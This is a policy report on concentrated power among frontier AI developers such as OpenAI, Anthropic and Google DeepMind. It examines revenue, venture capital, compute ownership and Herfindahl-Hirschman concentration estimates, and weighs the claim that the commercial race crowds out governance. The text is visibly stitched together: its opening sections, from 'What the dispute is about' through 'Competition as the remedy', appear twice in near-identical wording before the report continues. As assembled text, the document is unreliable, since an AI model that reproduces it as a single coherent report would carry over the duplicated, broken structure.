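# Concentrated power in frontier AI companies, and whether the commercial race crowds out its governance

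## What the dispute is about

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. In late 2026 the leading ones are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). They compete with Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. Many writers on technology policy argue that this arrangement gives a few companies, or the people who run them, too much power. Some critics also say that commercial competition has pushed the problem out of public debate and policy. Someone can think that OpenAI or Google has too much power and still doubt that competition is what keeps governments from doing anything about it.

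### What the companies sell, and why each fears being late

Frontier developers sell chat assistants, metered access that lets customers build a model into their own software, and increasingly agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) describes expert users whose agents book restaurants, compare health insurance plans and run cafes, and reports that agents had become a mass-market consumer product by November 2026.

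A commercial race exists when each developer expects to lose customers, capital or staff if it releases later than the others. These pressures are easiest to see at Anthropic, because in October 2026 it had to publish a prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a long review of the prospectus, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) counts that as a weak quarter. He connects it with a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with rivals', though he also mentions claims that the weakness was partly seasonal. If 45% growth in a quarter looks like losing ground, a developer that delays a release by a few months stands to lose substantial revenue.

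The need to raise capital adds to the pressure. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy compute, the computing capacity that trains and runs models, at roughly $800 billion. City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up* reports that the company raised $65 billion days before it first filed to go public, in June 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, were also preparing to go public. Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* reports that analysts thought it might matter a great deal which company went first, because investors might not want to buy into two giant AI offerings at once.

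The evidence on staff is more mixed, because a company can lose people by moving too fast as well as by delaying. Anthropic began in 2021, when a group of researchers left OpenAI, so a developer can lose staff to a new rival. But those researchers left because OpenAI's pace alarmed them, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

AI companies have another reason to fear being second, one peculiar to their industry. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI do the research that produces the next AI, and as a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. On that reasoning, a late developer would fall further behind with each generation of AI.

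### The argument about power

Critics of the frontier developers argue that a few private firms control the most capable AI systems, that this control gives them power over other people, and that this power lacks adequate checks. Together, these claims describe a concentration of power, in which a few people can get what they want over others' resistance, with little to check them. Each claim needs its own support, but much of the writing on the subject shows only that a few firms are very large. Market concentration (a large share of sales, compute or capital in few hands) may or may not give a firm power over people, since even a company with half of a market has little power over customers who can quickly leave.

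The critics' strongest claim is about control. Sarah Myers West is managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that campaigns against corporate power in technology. She wrote in early 2024 that a handful of firms hold the cloud infrastructure, data and labour that large models need. In *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI*, she adds that the same firms have steered AI research for a decade through careers, conferences and the measures the field uses to judge success.

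It is harder to show that such control brings power over others. In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026) recount how officials in Saline township, Michigan, a place of 3,000 people, voted to reject a data centre that OpenAI and Oracle backed. The developers sued and forced a settlement, and the project went ahead. They plainly got their way over resistance, but they used money and lawyers to do it, and an oil company could have done the same without owning an AI model. The premise needs cases in which the power comes from the model or from access to it.

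Anthropic concedes part of the point in its prospectus, warning that AI at scale could "concentrate power and wealth both within and between countries" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The passage does not specify who would end up with the power or name Anthropic.

The dispute about checks is over what counts as "adequate". Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust of financially disinterested people that elects a majority of the company's board. It also reports that a company of Anthropic's founders has 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. Readers who think Anthropic is an ordinary software business will find this arrangement unusually strict, but those who accept the first two premises may find it far too weak, since most of the people whom the power would affect hold no shares and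 elect no trustees.

### The claim that the race crowds out governance

The critics also argue that the commercial race displaces the governance of concentrated power, a claim this report calls "crowding out". None of the three sources most often cited in support makes exactly that claim.

The journalist Parmy Olson published *Supremacy*, a history of OpenAI and DeepMind, in 2024. Its theme is that Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who lead the two laboratories, each tried and failed to keep powerful AI out of the hands of profit-driven corporations. Olson's own summary of the book, *AI's Journey from Good Intentions to Supremacy and Exploitation*, calls the lack of oversight the biggest problem in AI. In an interview with the editor Justin Hendrix, published as *The Race for AI Supremacy* (Hendrix, 2024), she said she would have liked to call the book *Governance*, except that nobody would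 have bought it. She came closest to claiming that the race crowds out governance when she recalled the researchers who had warned about large language models before ChatGPT, two of whom Google fired. She said she no longer heard such voices as loudly as in the first months after ChatGPT's release, but added, "it might just be me because of my filter bubble". Her remark is therefore an impression, and it concerns critics who mainly addressed bias and misinformation rather than corporate power.

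How the book was marketed and reviewed may be better evidence than what Olson said about it. Pan Macmillan's synopsis of *Supremacy* focuses on whether Hassabis or Altman will win. Hiltzik, in *A new book chronicles the battle over AI*, reviewed it as the chronicle of a business battle and complained mainly that Olson took the technology's promise too seriously. Many readers therefore encountered a book about control as a story about winners. This is only one book, though, and publishers have long favored stories of rivalry.

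The AI Now Institute makes a broader claim. *Artificial Power*, the overview of its 2025 report, objects to a "misplaced focus" on whether particular AI products are good or bad, when the question should be whether OpenAI's "unaccountable power" is good for society. *AI's False Gods*, a chapter of the report, blames this power on talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across the board), fear of human extinction, and above all the idea of an arms race between the United States and China, which the institute thinks "insulates" American AI firms "from regulatory friction". The race in this account is mostly between countries, and rivalry between OpenAI and Google plays a smaller part.

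Schneier and Sanders, writing in *The Guardian* in July 2026, place the blame elsewhere. They sympathise with the American protests against data centres but worry that the focus on buildings "obscures the larger impacts of AI on people's lives", by which they mean the companies' concentrated power and political influence. They also blame the companies for focusing on "AI safety". Political committees linked to Anthropic and to OpenAI had spent millions arguing over it on opposite sides of a congressional primary in New York. Schneier and Sanders think this quarrel suits both companies, because both profit from the idea that their products are dangerously powerful. The essay offers no direct evidence for this claim about motive. The claim also fits poorly with the idea that the commercial race crowds out governance, since Schneier and Sanders treat the two rivals as "fundamentally on the same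 side politically".

*Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (Scott, 2026) argues that two seemingly opposed camps point toward the same future. The first is a coalition of technology companies that called in July 2026 for wider use of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The second is a group of employees at frontier developers who released a letter four days later, *Pacing the Frontier*, which drew more than 1,300 signatures.

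These writers all complain that people argue about something else while the companies gain power. They disagree about whether that distraction is the merits of chatbots, superintelligence, China, electricity bills or openness. The thesis that commercial competition drew attention away from the companies' power is largely a composite of their views, and it needs evidence from cases.

### Three versions and their tests

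Crowding out can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

| Version | The claim | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | People discuss concentrated power less | As competition grows, a smaller share of news coverage, hearings and campaigns on AI deals with who controls it | That share holds steady or rises |
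| Decision | Companies and governments drop, weaken or never adopt safeguards because of competition | A safeguard goes after a rival's move, and records from the time give the rival as the reason | Safeguards survive strong competition, or disappear where no rival was pressing |
| Framing | The question changes from who should hold this power to who will win | Laws and strategies take a lead over rivals as the goal, and count limits on companies as a cost | Lawmakers and courts ask who may control the systems, and act on the answer |

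For the version of the claim about attention, the subject's share of AI coverage matters more than the amount, because AI coverage has grown so much that almost any topic within it will have grown too. The critics' own output is also a poor measure, since it shows that the subject has not vanished but is little evidence of how many people are listening. In the autumn of 2026, for example, the AI Now Institute testified before the New York City Council and issued a statement on a bill in Congress, and the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, published *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* (2026), a report on how agents could concentrate market and political power.

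The decision version is hard to establish because it requires showing a cause. A company that wants to drop a costly safeguard has a reason to blame its competitors, so even a written explanation may be an excuse. Anthropic's position on slowing down is an example. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, the company will accept embedded evaluators but will do the rest of what *Pacing the Frontier* calls for only if the whole industry does it. Rivalry may be the obstacle, or Anthropic may not want to slow down in any case. We could tell only from what Anthropic did after its rivals agreed to the same terms.

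The framing version of the claim can be true even as AI companies get more attention. Transformer quotes the first line of the American government's 2025 AI Action Plan, which describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance". A plan like that can lead to many articles about AI companies in which nobody asks whether the companies should have the power they have. The AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action* responds that AI is "a fight about power, not progress". The framing version is too easy to confirm by picking quotations, so actions should count for more than slogans.

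### Competition as the remedy

A serious opposing view holds that the race is a remedy for concentrated power rather than a distraction from it. Power over others depends on their having no alternative. When several companies race to release better and cheaper models, customers have alternatives, and the harder the companies race, the less any one of them can dictate. Rules that slow every company down might even protect whichever one is ahead.

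Until recently, the industry's economics seemed to favor this view. In December 2025, Noahpinion asked whether AI would turn out like solar power or airlines, vitally important but barely profitable, as its later post *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money* (spring 2026) recounts. Companies with such thin profits have little money to spend on buying influence. The number of credible suppliers has also grown internationally. Stanford University's annual AI Index found in April 2026 that the American lead over China had nearly disappeared, as SiliconANGLE's *China has erased the US lead in AI* (2026) reports.

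Chinese developers give away many of their models. In their August 2026 essay *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, Schneier and Sanders point out that some of these run on personal computers, and praise Apertus, a model that Swiss public institutions built on public computing infrastructure. They want society to steer AI away from consolidating power, and say that slowing it down should not be the goal. The open-weight coalition makes a similar case for wide access and, by Scott's count, grew from 25 companies and organisations to more than 270 in ten days. Its members have their own interests at stake, most obviously Nvidia, which sells chips to whoever runs the models, but they still supply alternatives.

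Even Olson leans this way. She told Hendrix she hoped a breakup of Google would lead to a more competitive market and "put that power in check". Anthropic's weak third quarter, when its models fell behind for a while and its growth slowed, slightly supports the same view.

It is unclear how far competition can serve as a remedy. The Noahpinion post adds that coding agents, and the revenue they brought Anthropic, had changed the picture of competition and profit since December. AI Now observed in 2025 that the challengers of 2023 had hardly altered the list of leading firms, and that the largest of them depended on Microsoft, Amazon or Google. Olson describes large technology companies taking over promising start-ups through deals that they structured to avoid antitrust rules. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that dominant firms could absorb their failing rivals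 after a crash, as happened with the railroads, unless regulators act first. Competition also helps customers, but the residents of Saline township were not customers, and a second data-centre company would not have helped them.

I expect that new entrants, falling prices and frequent changes in which company leads would support the dispersal view, while acquisitions and customers who cannot switch would weaken it.

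## What the dispute is about

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. In late 2026 the leading ones are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, compete with them. Many writers on technology policy argue that this arrangement gives a few companies, or the people who run them, too much power. Some critics also say that commercial competition has pushed the problem out of public debate and policy. Someone can accept the first claim and still doubt that competition is what keeps governments from acting on it.

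### What the companies sell, and why each fears being late

Frontier developers sell the use of their models through chat assistants, metered access that lets customers build a model into their own software, and increasingly agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. In *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, Colville (2026) describes expert users whose agents book restaurants, compare health insurance plans and even run cafes, and reports that agents had become a mass-market consumer product by November 2026.

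A commercial race exists when each developer expects to lose customers, capital or staff if it releases later than the others. These pressures are easiest to see at Anthropic, which in October 2026 published a prospectus, the document in which a company describes itself to investors before selling shares to the public. Its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, up 45% from the second, yet the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers that a weak quarter. He links the weakness to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with rivals', though he also mentions claims that it was partly seasonal. If a company can appear to lose ground while growing 45% in a quarter, releasing a model a few months late could mean losing a lot of revenue.

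The need for capital adds to the pressure. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy compute, the computing capacity that trains and runs models, at roughly $800 billion. City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up* reports that the company first filed to go public in June 2026, days after raising $65 billion. OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, were also moving to raise money from the public, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* reports that analysts thought the order of the offerings might be decisive, since investors might not want two giant AI offerings at once.

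A developer can lose staff to a new rival by moving too fast as well as by moving too slowly. In 2021, a group of researchers left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. They left because OpenAI's pace alarmed them, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

AI companies have another reason to fear being second, one peculiar to their industry. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI do the research that produces the next AI, and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. On that reasoning, a late developer would not only lose sales but also fall further behind with each new generation of AI.

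### The argument about power

The case against the frontier developers rests on three premises: a few private firms control the most capable AI systems, this control gives them power over other people, and this power lacks adequate checks. Together, the premises describe a concentration of power, in which a few people can get what they want over others' resistance, with little to check them. Each premise needs its own support, and it is easy to end up proving only that a few firms are very large. Market concentration, in which a few firms hold a large share of sales, compute or capital, may or may not give those firms power over anyone. For example, a company with half of a market has little power over customers who can quickly switch to a competitor.

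Critics' strongest claim is about control. Sarah Myers West is managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that challenges corporate power in technology. In *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI*, she wrote in early 2024 that a handful of firms hold the cloud infrastructure, data and labour that large models need. She added that the same firms have steered AI research for a decade through careers, conferences and the measures the field uses to judge success.

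It is harder to show that such control brings power over others. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders give an example in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026). Officials in Saline township, Michigan, which has 3,000 people, voted to reject a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued and forced a settlement, and the project went ahead. This is a clear case of power over others, because the developers got their way despite resistance. But they did so with money and lawyers, and an oil company could have done the same without owning an AI model. To support the premise, we would need cases in which a company gets its way through the model itself or through access to it.

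Anthropic concedes part of the point in its prospectus, where it warns that AI at scale could "concentrate power and wealth both within and between countries" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The company does not name itself in that passage among those who might gain that power.

The dispute about checks is over what counts as "adequate". Anthropic can point to a trust of financially disinterested people that elects a majority of its board. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company of its founders also gets 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. A reader who thinks Anthropic is an ordinary software business will find the trust unusually strict, but a reader who accepts the other two premises may find it far too little, since most of the people the power would affect hold no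 shares and choose no trustees.

### The claim that the race crowds out governance

Critics also claim that the commercial race crowds out the governance of concentrated power. The claim draws on three sources but does not appear in exactly this form in any of them.

In *Supremacy* (2024), a history of OpenAI and DeepMind, the journalist Parmy Olson argues that their leaders, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, each tried and failed to keep powerful AI out of the hands of profit-driven corporations. In her summary of the book, *AI’s Journey from Good Intentions to Supremacy and Exploitation*, she calls the lack of oversight the biggest problem in AI. She told Hendrix (2024), in *The Race for AI Supremacy*, that she would have liked to call the book *Governance*, but that nobody would have bought it.

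Olson came closest to the crowding-out claim in the same conversation. She recalled the researchers who had warned about large language models before ChatGPT, two of whom Google fired, and said she no longer heard such voices as loudly as in the first months after ChatGPT's release. She added that "it might just be me because of my filter bubble". Her remark is therefore an impression, and it concerns critics whose main subjects were bias and misinformation rather than corporate power.

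The reception of Olson's *Supremacy* may be better evidence than what Olson said about the book. In its synopsis, Pan Macmillan asks whether Hassabis or Altman will win. Hiltzik's review, *A new book chronicles the battle over AI*, treats it as the chronicle of a business battle and mainly criticizes Olson for taking the technology's promise too seriously. At least some readers thus took a book about control as a story about who would win. This is only one book, though, and publishers tend to favor stories about rivals.

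The AI Now Institute makes a broader claim. In *Artificial Power*, the summary of its 2025 report, it objects to a "misplaced focus" on whether particular AI products are good or bad, and says people should be asking whether OpenAI's "unaccountable power" is good for society. In a chapter of the report, *AI's False Gods* (2025), the institute blames talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across the board), fear of human extinction, and the idea of an arms race between the United States and China, which in its view "insulates" American AI firms from regulation. The race in this account is mostly between countries, and rivalry between OpenAI and Google plays a smaller part.

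Schneier and Sanders, writing in *The Guardian* in July 2026, sympathise with the American protests against data centres but worry that the focus on buildings "obscures the larger impacts of AI on people’s lives", meaning the companies' concentrated power and political influence. They also blame the companies for making "AI safety" the subject of debate. Political committees linked to Anthropic and to OpenAI had spent millions on opposite sides of a congressional primary in New York, arguing over that issue. Schneier and Sanders think the quarrel suits both companies because both profit from the idea that their products are dangerously powerful. The essay offers no direct evidence for this claim about motive. It also treats the two rivals as "fundamentally on the same side politically", which fits poorly with the claim that competition between companies crowds out governance.

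In July 2026 a coalition of technology companies called for wider use of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter organised by employees of frontier developers, appeared four days later and drew more than 1,300 signatures. Scott (2026) argues in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* that the two camps, though they looked like opponents, point toward the same future.

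These writers all complain that people argue about something else while the companies gain power. They disagree about whether the distraction is the merits of chatbots, superintelligence, China, data centres or openness. The thesis that commercial competition drew attention away from the companies' power is largely a composite of their views, and only cases can show whether it is true.

### Three versions and their tests

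Crowding out can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

| Version | The claim | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | People discuss concentrated power less | As competition grows, a smaller share of news coverage, hearings and campaigns on AI deals with who controls it | That share holds steady or rises |
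| Decision | Companies and governments drop, weaken or never adopt safeguards because of competition | A safeguard goes after a rival's move, and records from the time give the rival as the reason | Safeguards survive strong competition, or disappear where no rival was pressing |
| Framing | The question changes from who should hold this power to who will win | Laws and strategies take a lead over rivals as the goal, and count limits on companies as a cost | Lawmakers and courts ask who may control the systems, and act on the answer |

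The attention version of the claim depends more on the subject's share of AI coverage than on the amount, because almost any AI topic will get more coverage when coverage of AI as a whole grows. The critics' own output is also a poor measure, since it shows that they are still raising the subject but not how many people are listening. In the autumn of 2026, the AI Now Institute testified before the New York City Council and issued a statement on a bill in Congress. In November, the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, published *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* (2026), a report on how agents could concentrate market and political power.

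The decision version is hard to establish because it requires showing a cause. A company that wants to drop a burdensome safeguard has reason to blame its competitors, so even a written explanation may be an excuse. Anthropic's position on slowing down is an example. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, the company will accept embedded evaluators but will do the rest of *Pacing the Frontier* only if the whole industry does it. Rivalry may be the obstacle, or Anthropic may not want to slow down in any case. Only its conduct after rivals had agreed to the same terms could show which is true.

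The framing version of the claim can be true even while attention to AI companies rises. Transformer quotes the first line of the American government's AI Action Plan of 2025, which has the United States "in a race to achieve global dominance". A plan like that can prompt many articles about AI companies in which nobody asks whether they should have their power. In *A Roadmap for Action*, the AI Now Institute insists instead that this is "a fight about power, not progress". Anyone can confirm the framing version by picking quotations, so actions should count for more than slogans.

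### Competition as the remedy

The opposing view is that the race is a remedy for concentrated power. Power over people depends on their lacking alternatives. Several companies racing to release better and cheaper models give customers alternatives, and the harder the companies race, the less any one of them can dictate terms. On this view, attention to the race does not distract from the problem of concentration, and rules that slow every company down might even protect whichever one is ahead.

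Until recently, the industry's economics seemed to support this view. *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money*, a spring 2026 post on the blog Noahpinion, recalls its author wondering the previous December whether AI would turn out like solar power or airlines, vital but barely profitable. Companies in such a business have little money to spend on influence. Credible suppliers have also emerged in more countries. Stanford University's annual AI Index found in April 2026 that the American lead over China had nearly disappeared, according to SiliconANGLE's *China has erased the US lead in AI* (2026).

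Chinese developers also give many of their models away. In their August essay *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) point out that some of these models can run on personal computers. They praise Apertus, a model that Swiss public institutions built on public computing infrastructure. They want society to steer AI away from consolidating power, and say explicitly that slowing AI down should not be the goal. The open-weight coalition also wants wide access and, by Scott's count, grew from 25 companies and organisations to more than 270 in ten days. Its members have their own interests at stake, most obviously Nvidia, which sells chips to people who run models, but they still supply alternatives.

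Even Olson leans this way, telling Hendrix she hoped a breakup of Google would lead to a more competitive market and "put that power in check". Anthropic's weak third quarter, when its models fell behind for a while and its growth slowed, is slight evidence for the same view.

It is unclear how far competition can remedy concentrated power. The Noahpinion post argues that coding agents had transformed competition and profit since December. AI Now observed in 2025 that the list of leading firms had hardly changed in two years, and that Microsoft, Amazon and Google backed OpenAI and Anthropic. Olson describes large technology companies taking over promising start-ups through deals structured to avoid antitrust rules. *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (Wheeler, 2026) warns that a crash could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Competition also helps people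 as customers, and the residents of Saline township were not acting as customers, so a second data-centre company would not have helped them.

New entrants, falling prices and frequent changes of leader would support the view that competition disperses power. Acquisitions and customers who cannot switch would weaken it. Evidence that competition crowds out governance would not refute this view, because rivalry can loosen each company's hold on its customers and at the same time make each company less willing to hold back a risky model.

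### Other causes that would look the same

If a government shelves a rule on frontier developers during a period of fierce competition, the competition may be the reason, but so may several other things that tend to occur at the same time.

Rivalry with China is an old argument against regulation. Transformer traces it to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave the country behind Chinese competitors. AI Now lists later uses, against a federal data protection law and against a package of antitrust reforms in 2022. The race to sell generative AI explains little of this history, because ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that the race framing "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement". Critics of the commercial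 race use nearly the same phrase, but Ng was talking about a race between countries.

Government ideology is another possible explanation. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Some of his advisers oppose regulation even though they reject the idea that AGI is close, so fear of losing a race to AGI cannot be their reason. According to Climate and Community Institute's *AI First*, the federal government has made the AI "race" a national priority and built it into the bureaucracy, and the boom is the result of political decisions on subsidies, taxes and deregulation. But ideology also has limits as an explanation, because AI Now accuses the Biden administration of having removed obstacles for the industry in much the same way. Ideology is probably the better explanation where policy changes with the government but competition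 stays equally fierce.

The dispute also covers lobbying. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill on safety testing, with a warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". A year later the same firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political committee that raised over $100 million. Companies in most industries fight regulation, and a monopolist would too. In lobbying or any other case, the race is not the cause if a frontier developer with no competitors would have done the same thing.

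Olson's history suggests that the expense of developing AI may also have weakened its governance. In her telling, Altman and Hassabis gave up their plans for independent oversight largely because they needed money from companies that wanted profit and growth. Competition surely increased the expense, but a laboratory with no rivals would still have needed outside money, though perhaps less of it and later.

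## How concentrated frontier AI development is

Critics of the frontier developers start from the claim that a few private firms control the most capable AI systems. A developer needs chips, data centres and money to build such a system, and customers to keep going. A handful of firms are very large in each of these layers, but they are often not the same firms, and concentration varies a good deal between layers.

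### Chips and data centres

Nvidia, the American chip designer, has supplied most of the AI compute that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle have acquired so far, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much compute exists and who has it. Google is the exception because it designs its own chips, called TPUs. Measured in equivalents of the H100, a common Nvidia data-centre chip, Google's TPUs come to almost 4 million of the roughly 20 million that chip companies had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Manufacturing is even more concentrated, since Nvidia, AMD and Google all depend on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for their leading chips.

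There are also few large buyers. Nvidia's four or five largest customers have provided about half of its data-centre revenue since 2024, according to company disclosures cited by Epoch AI. Unlike start-ups, buyers of that size can bargain with Nvidia, and Google and Amazon can also fall back on their own chips.

The "hyperscalers", the companies that run the largest fleets of data centres, own most of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. Chinese companies together had just over 5%, and their share has been falling, though the estimate leaves out smuggled chips and any capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad.

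OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains. Google therefore sells computing capacity to a company whose models compete with Gemini. In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Colossus 1 holds about 300,000 H100 equivalents, around half of xAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025.

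A few companies own most of the world's AI compute, but the same analysis, which Epoch labels as tentative, finds that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20%. The rest probably went to smaller developers, to running open-weight models, and to other uses such as choosing what people see on Instagram.

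That may not last. In a deliberately simple illustration from Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year, while the world total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, they could keep quadrupling only if the world built data centres much faster, and it already spends nearly $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure. The illustration is more useful for showing how quickly a modest difference in growth rates adds up than as a forecast.

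### Capital

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised about $172.6 billion of the more than $206 billion that went into the ten largest venture deals of the first quarter of 2026, a figure often cited in arguments about concentration. The data come from the accounting firm KPMG's quarterly survey of venture capital (KPMG, 2026), which counted ten funding rounds of at least $2 billion. The $172.6 billion is the sum of the amounts KPMG lists for OpenAI ($122 billion), Anthropic ($30.6 billion) and xAI ($20 billion).

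The three companies thus took about 84% of the money in the ten biggest rounds, but that comparison leaves out every smaller deal. Their share of all venture capital invested worldwide that quarter was 52%, based on KPMG's count of $330.9 billion across 8,464 deals. Crowdfund Insider's *Venture Capital Hits Record Highs in Q1 2026 as AI Dominance Continues* (2026) reports a lower total of $285.5 billion from the data firm CB Insights, with only $7.5 billion for xAI and $30 billion for Anthropic. The three companies' share on those figures is 56%, so both counts put it above half.

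That quarter was unusual, however, and one OpenAI round made up most of the sum. American venture investment fell from $268.9 billion in the first quarter to $144.9 billion in the second, according to KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q2 2026* (2026). Even so, Anthropic raised $65 billion in the second quarter, which would be 45% of the American total if KPMG counted the whole round.

Venture figures also leave out Google DeepMind and Meta, whose parent companies fund them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the hyperscalers' capital spending at $156.1 billion for the same first quarter and projects $770 billion for the year. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised about as much in their best quarter as the hyperscalers spent in an ordinary one. The hyperscalers have also funded much of their spending from profits (Fortune, 2026), while OpenAI and Anthropic have to keep raising money from outside investors.

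### Revenue and users

OpenAI and Anthropic receive much of the revenue from generative AI. In late August 2026, *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $65 billion and OpenAI's at more than $40 billion. It compared these figures with an estimate by the research firm Exponential View that the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year, which would give the two companies just over half.

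It is uncertain whether OpenAI or Anthropic has more revenue, because they count sales through partners differently. When a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense, whereas OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) traces a reporting error to this difference. News outlets had reported in September that OpenAI's revenue was running at $70 billion a year. The correct figure was $50 billion, and the $70 billion came from an attempt to restate OpenAI's sales by Anthropic's method. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is about $67 billion, so the two companies were about level in the autumn when measured the same way.

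At the end of 2025 OpenAI had more than twice Anthropic's revenue, but by the following summer Anthropic had caught up or passed it. Growth has since become less dependable for both. Anthropic returned to an operating loss in the third quarter, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months earlier and nearly 20% below its projections for the quarter, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

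User numbers are a poor guide to which company is ahead in revenue. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI serves around one billion people. At $50 billion a year, its revenue is about $50 per user, including what businesses pay. Anthropic caught up largely by selling coding agents to customers who spend far more than that, so OpenAI's user base has not given it a secure lead. A billion users may still matter for other reasons, such as influence over what people read and believe.

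### Putting a number on concentration

Competition authorities often summarise a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. If four firms have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market, the squares are 1,600, 900, 400 and 100, so the index is 3,000. A monopoly would score 10,000, and a hundred equal firms would score 100. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the firm with 40% of the market contributes more than half of the total. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two firms' shares, so if the firms with 30% and 10% merged, it would rise by 600.

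Under the 2023 merger guidelines from the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, a market counts as highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. The agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it produces such a market and raises the index by more than 100 points. The invented market's index is far above 1,800. A high index is not illegal in itself, because the threshold applies only to mergers.

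Real shares are harder to come by, because developers publish so little on a common basis. Epoch's estimates of compute use are probably the best available:

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.8% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.4% | 377 |
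| Meta | 996,000 | 16.3% | 264 |
| xAI (SpaceX) | 615,000 | 10.0% | 101 |
| Total | 6,127,000 | 100% | 2,219 |

An index of about 2,220 is above the American threshold of 1,800, but so is the index for any list of five firms, since even five firms of equal size would score 2,000. The estimates are also imprecise. Epoch's range for Google DeepMind is about 1 million to 2.5 million, and the top of that range would raise the index to about 2,450.

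The concentration index depends far more on how the market is defined. About 16 million H100 equivalents were probably in operation worldwide at the end of 2025, and the same five developers' shares of that total add only about 325 points to the index. If the market is defined by who owns the compute, Google has 25%, Meta has about 10%, and the other three hyperscalers split 36%. The index is then between 1,200 and 1,600, provided that the remaining chips are spread over many smaller owners. If the market is defined by revenue, Anthropic's $65 billion and OpenAI's $40 billion in a $200 billion market give about 1,460 points on their own, and a third company with 19% of sales would raise the index above 1,800. Counting OpenAI's partner sales the way Anthropic counts its own would raise it further.

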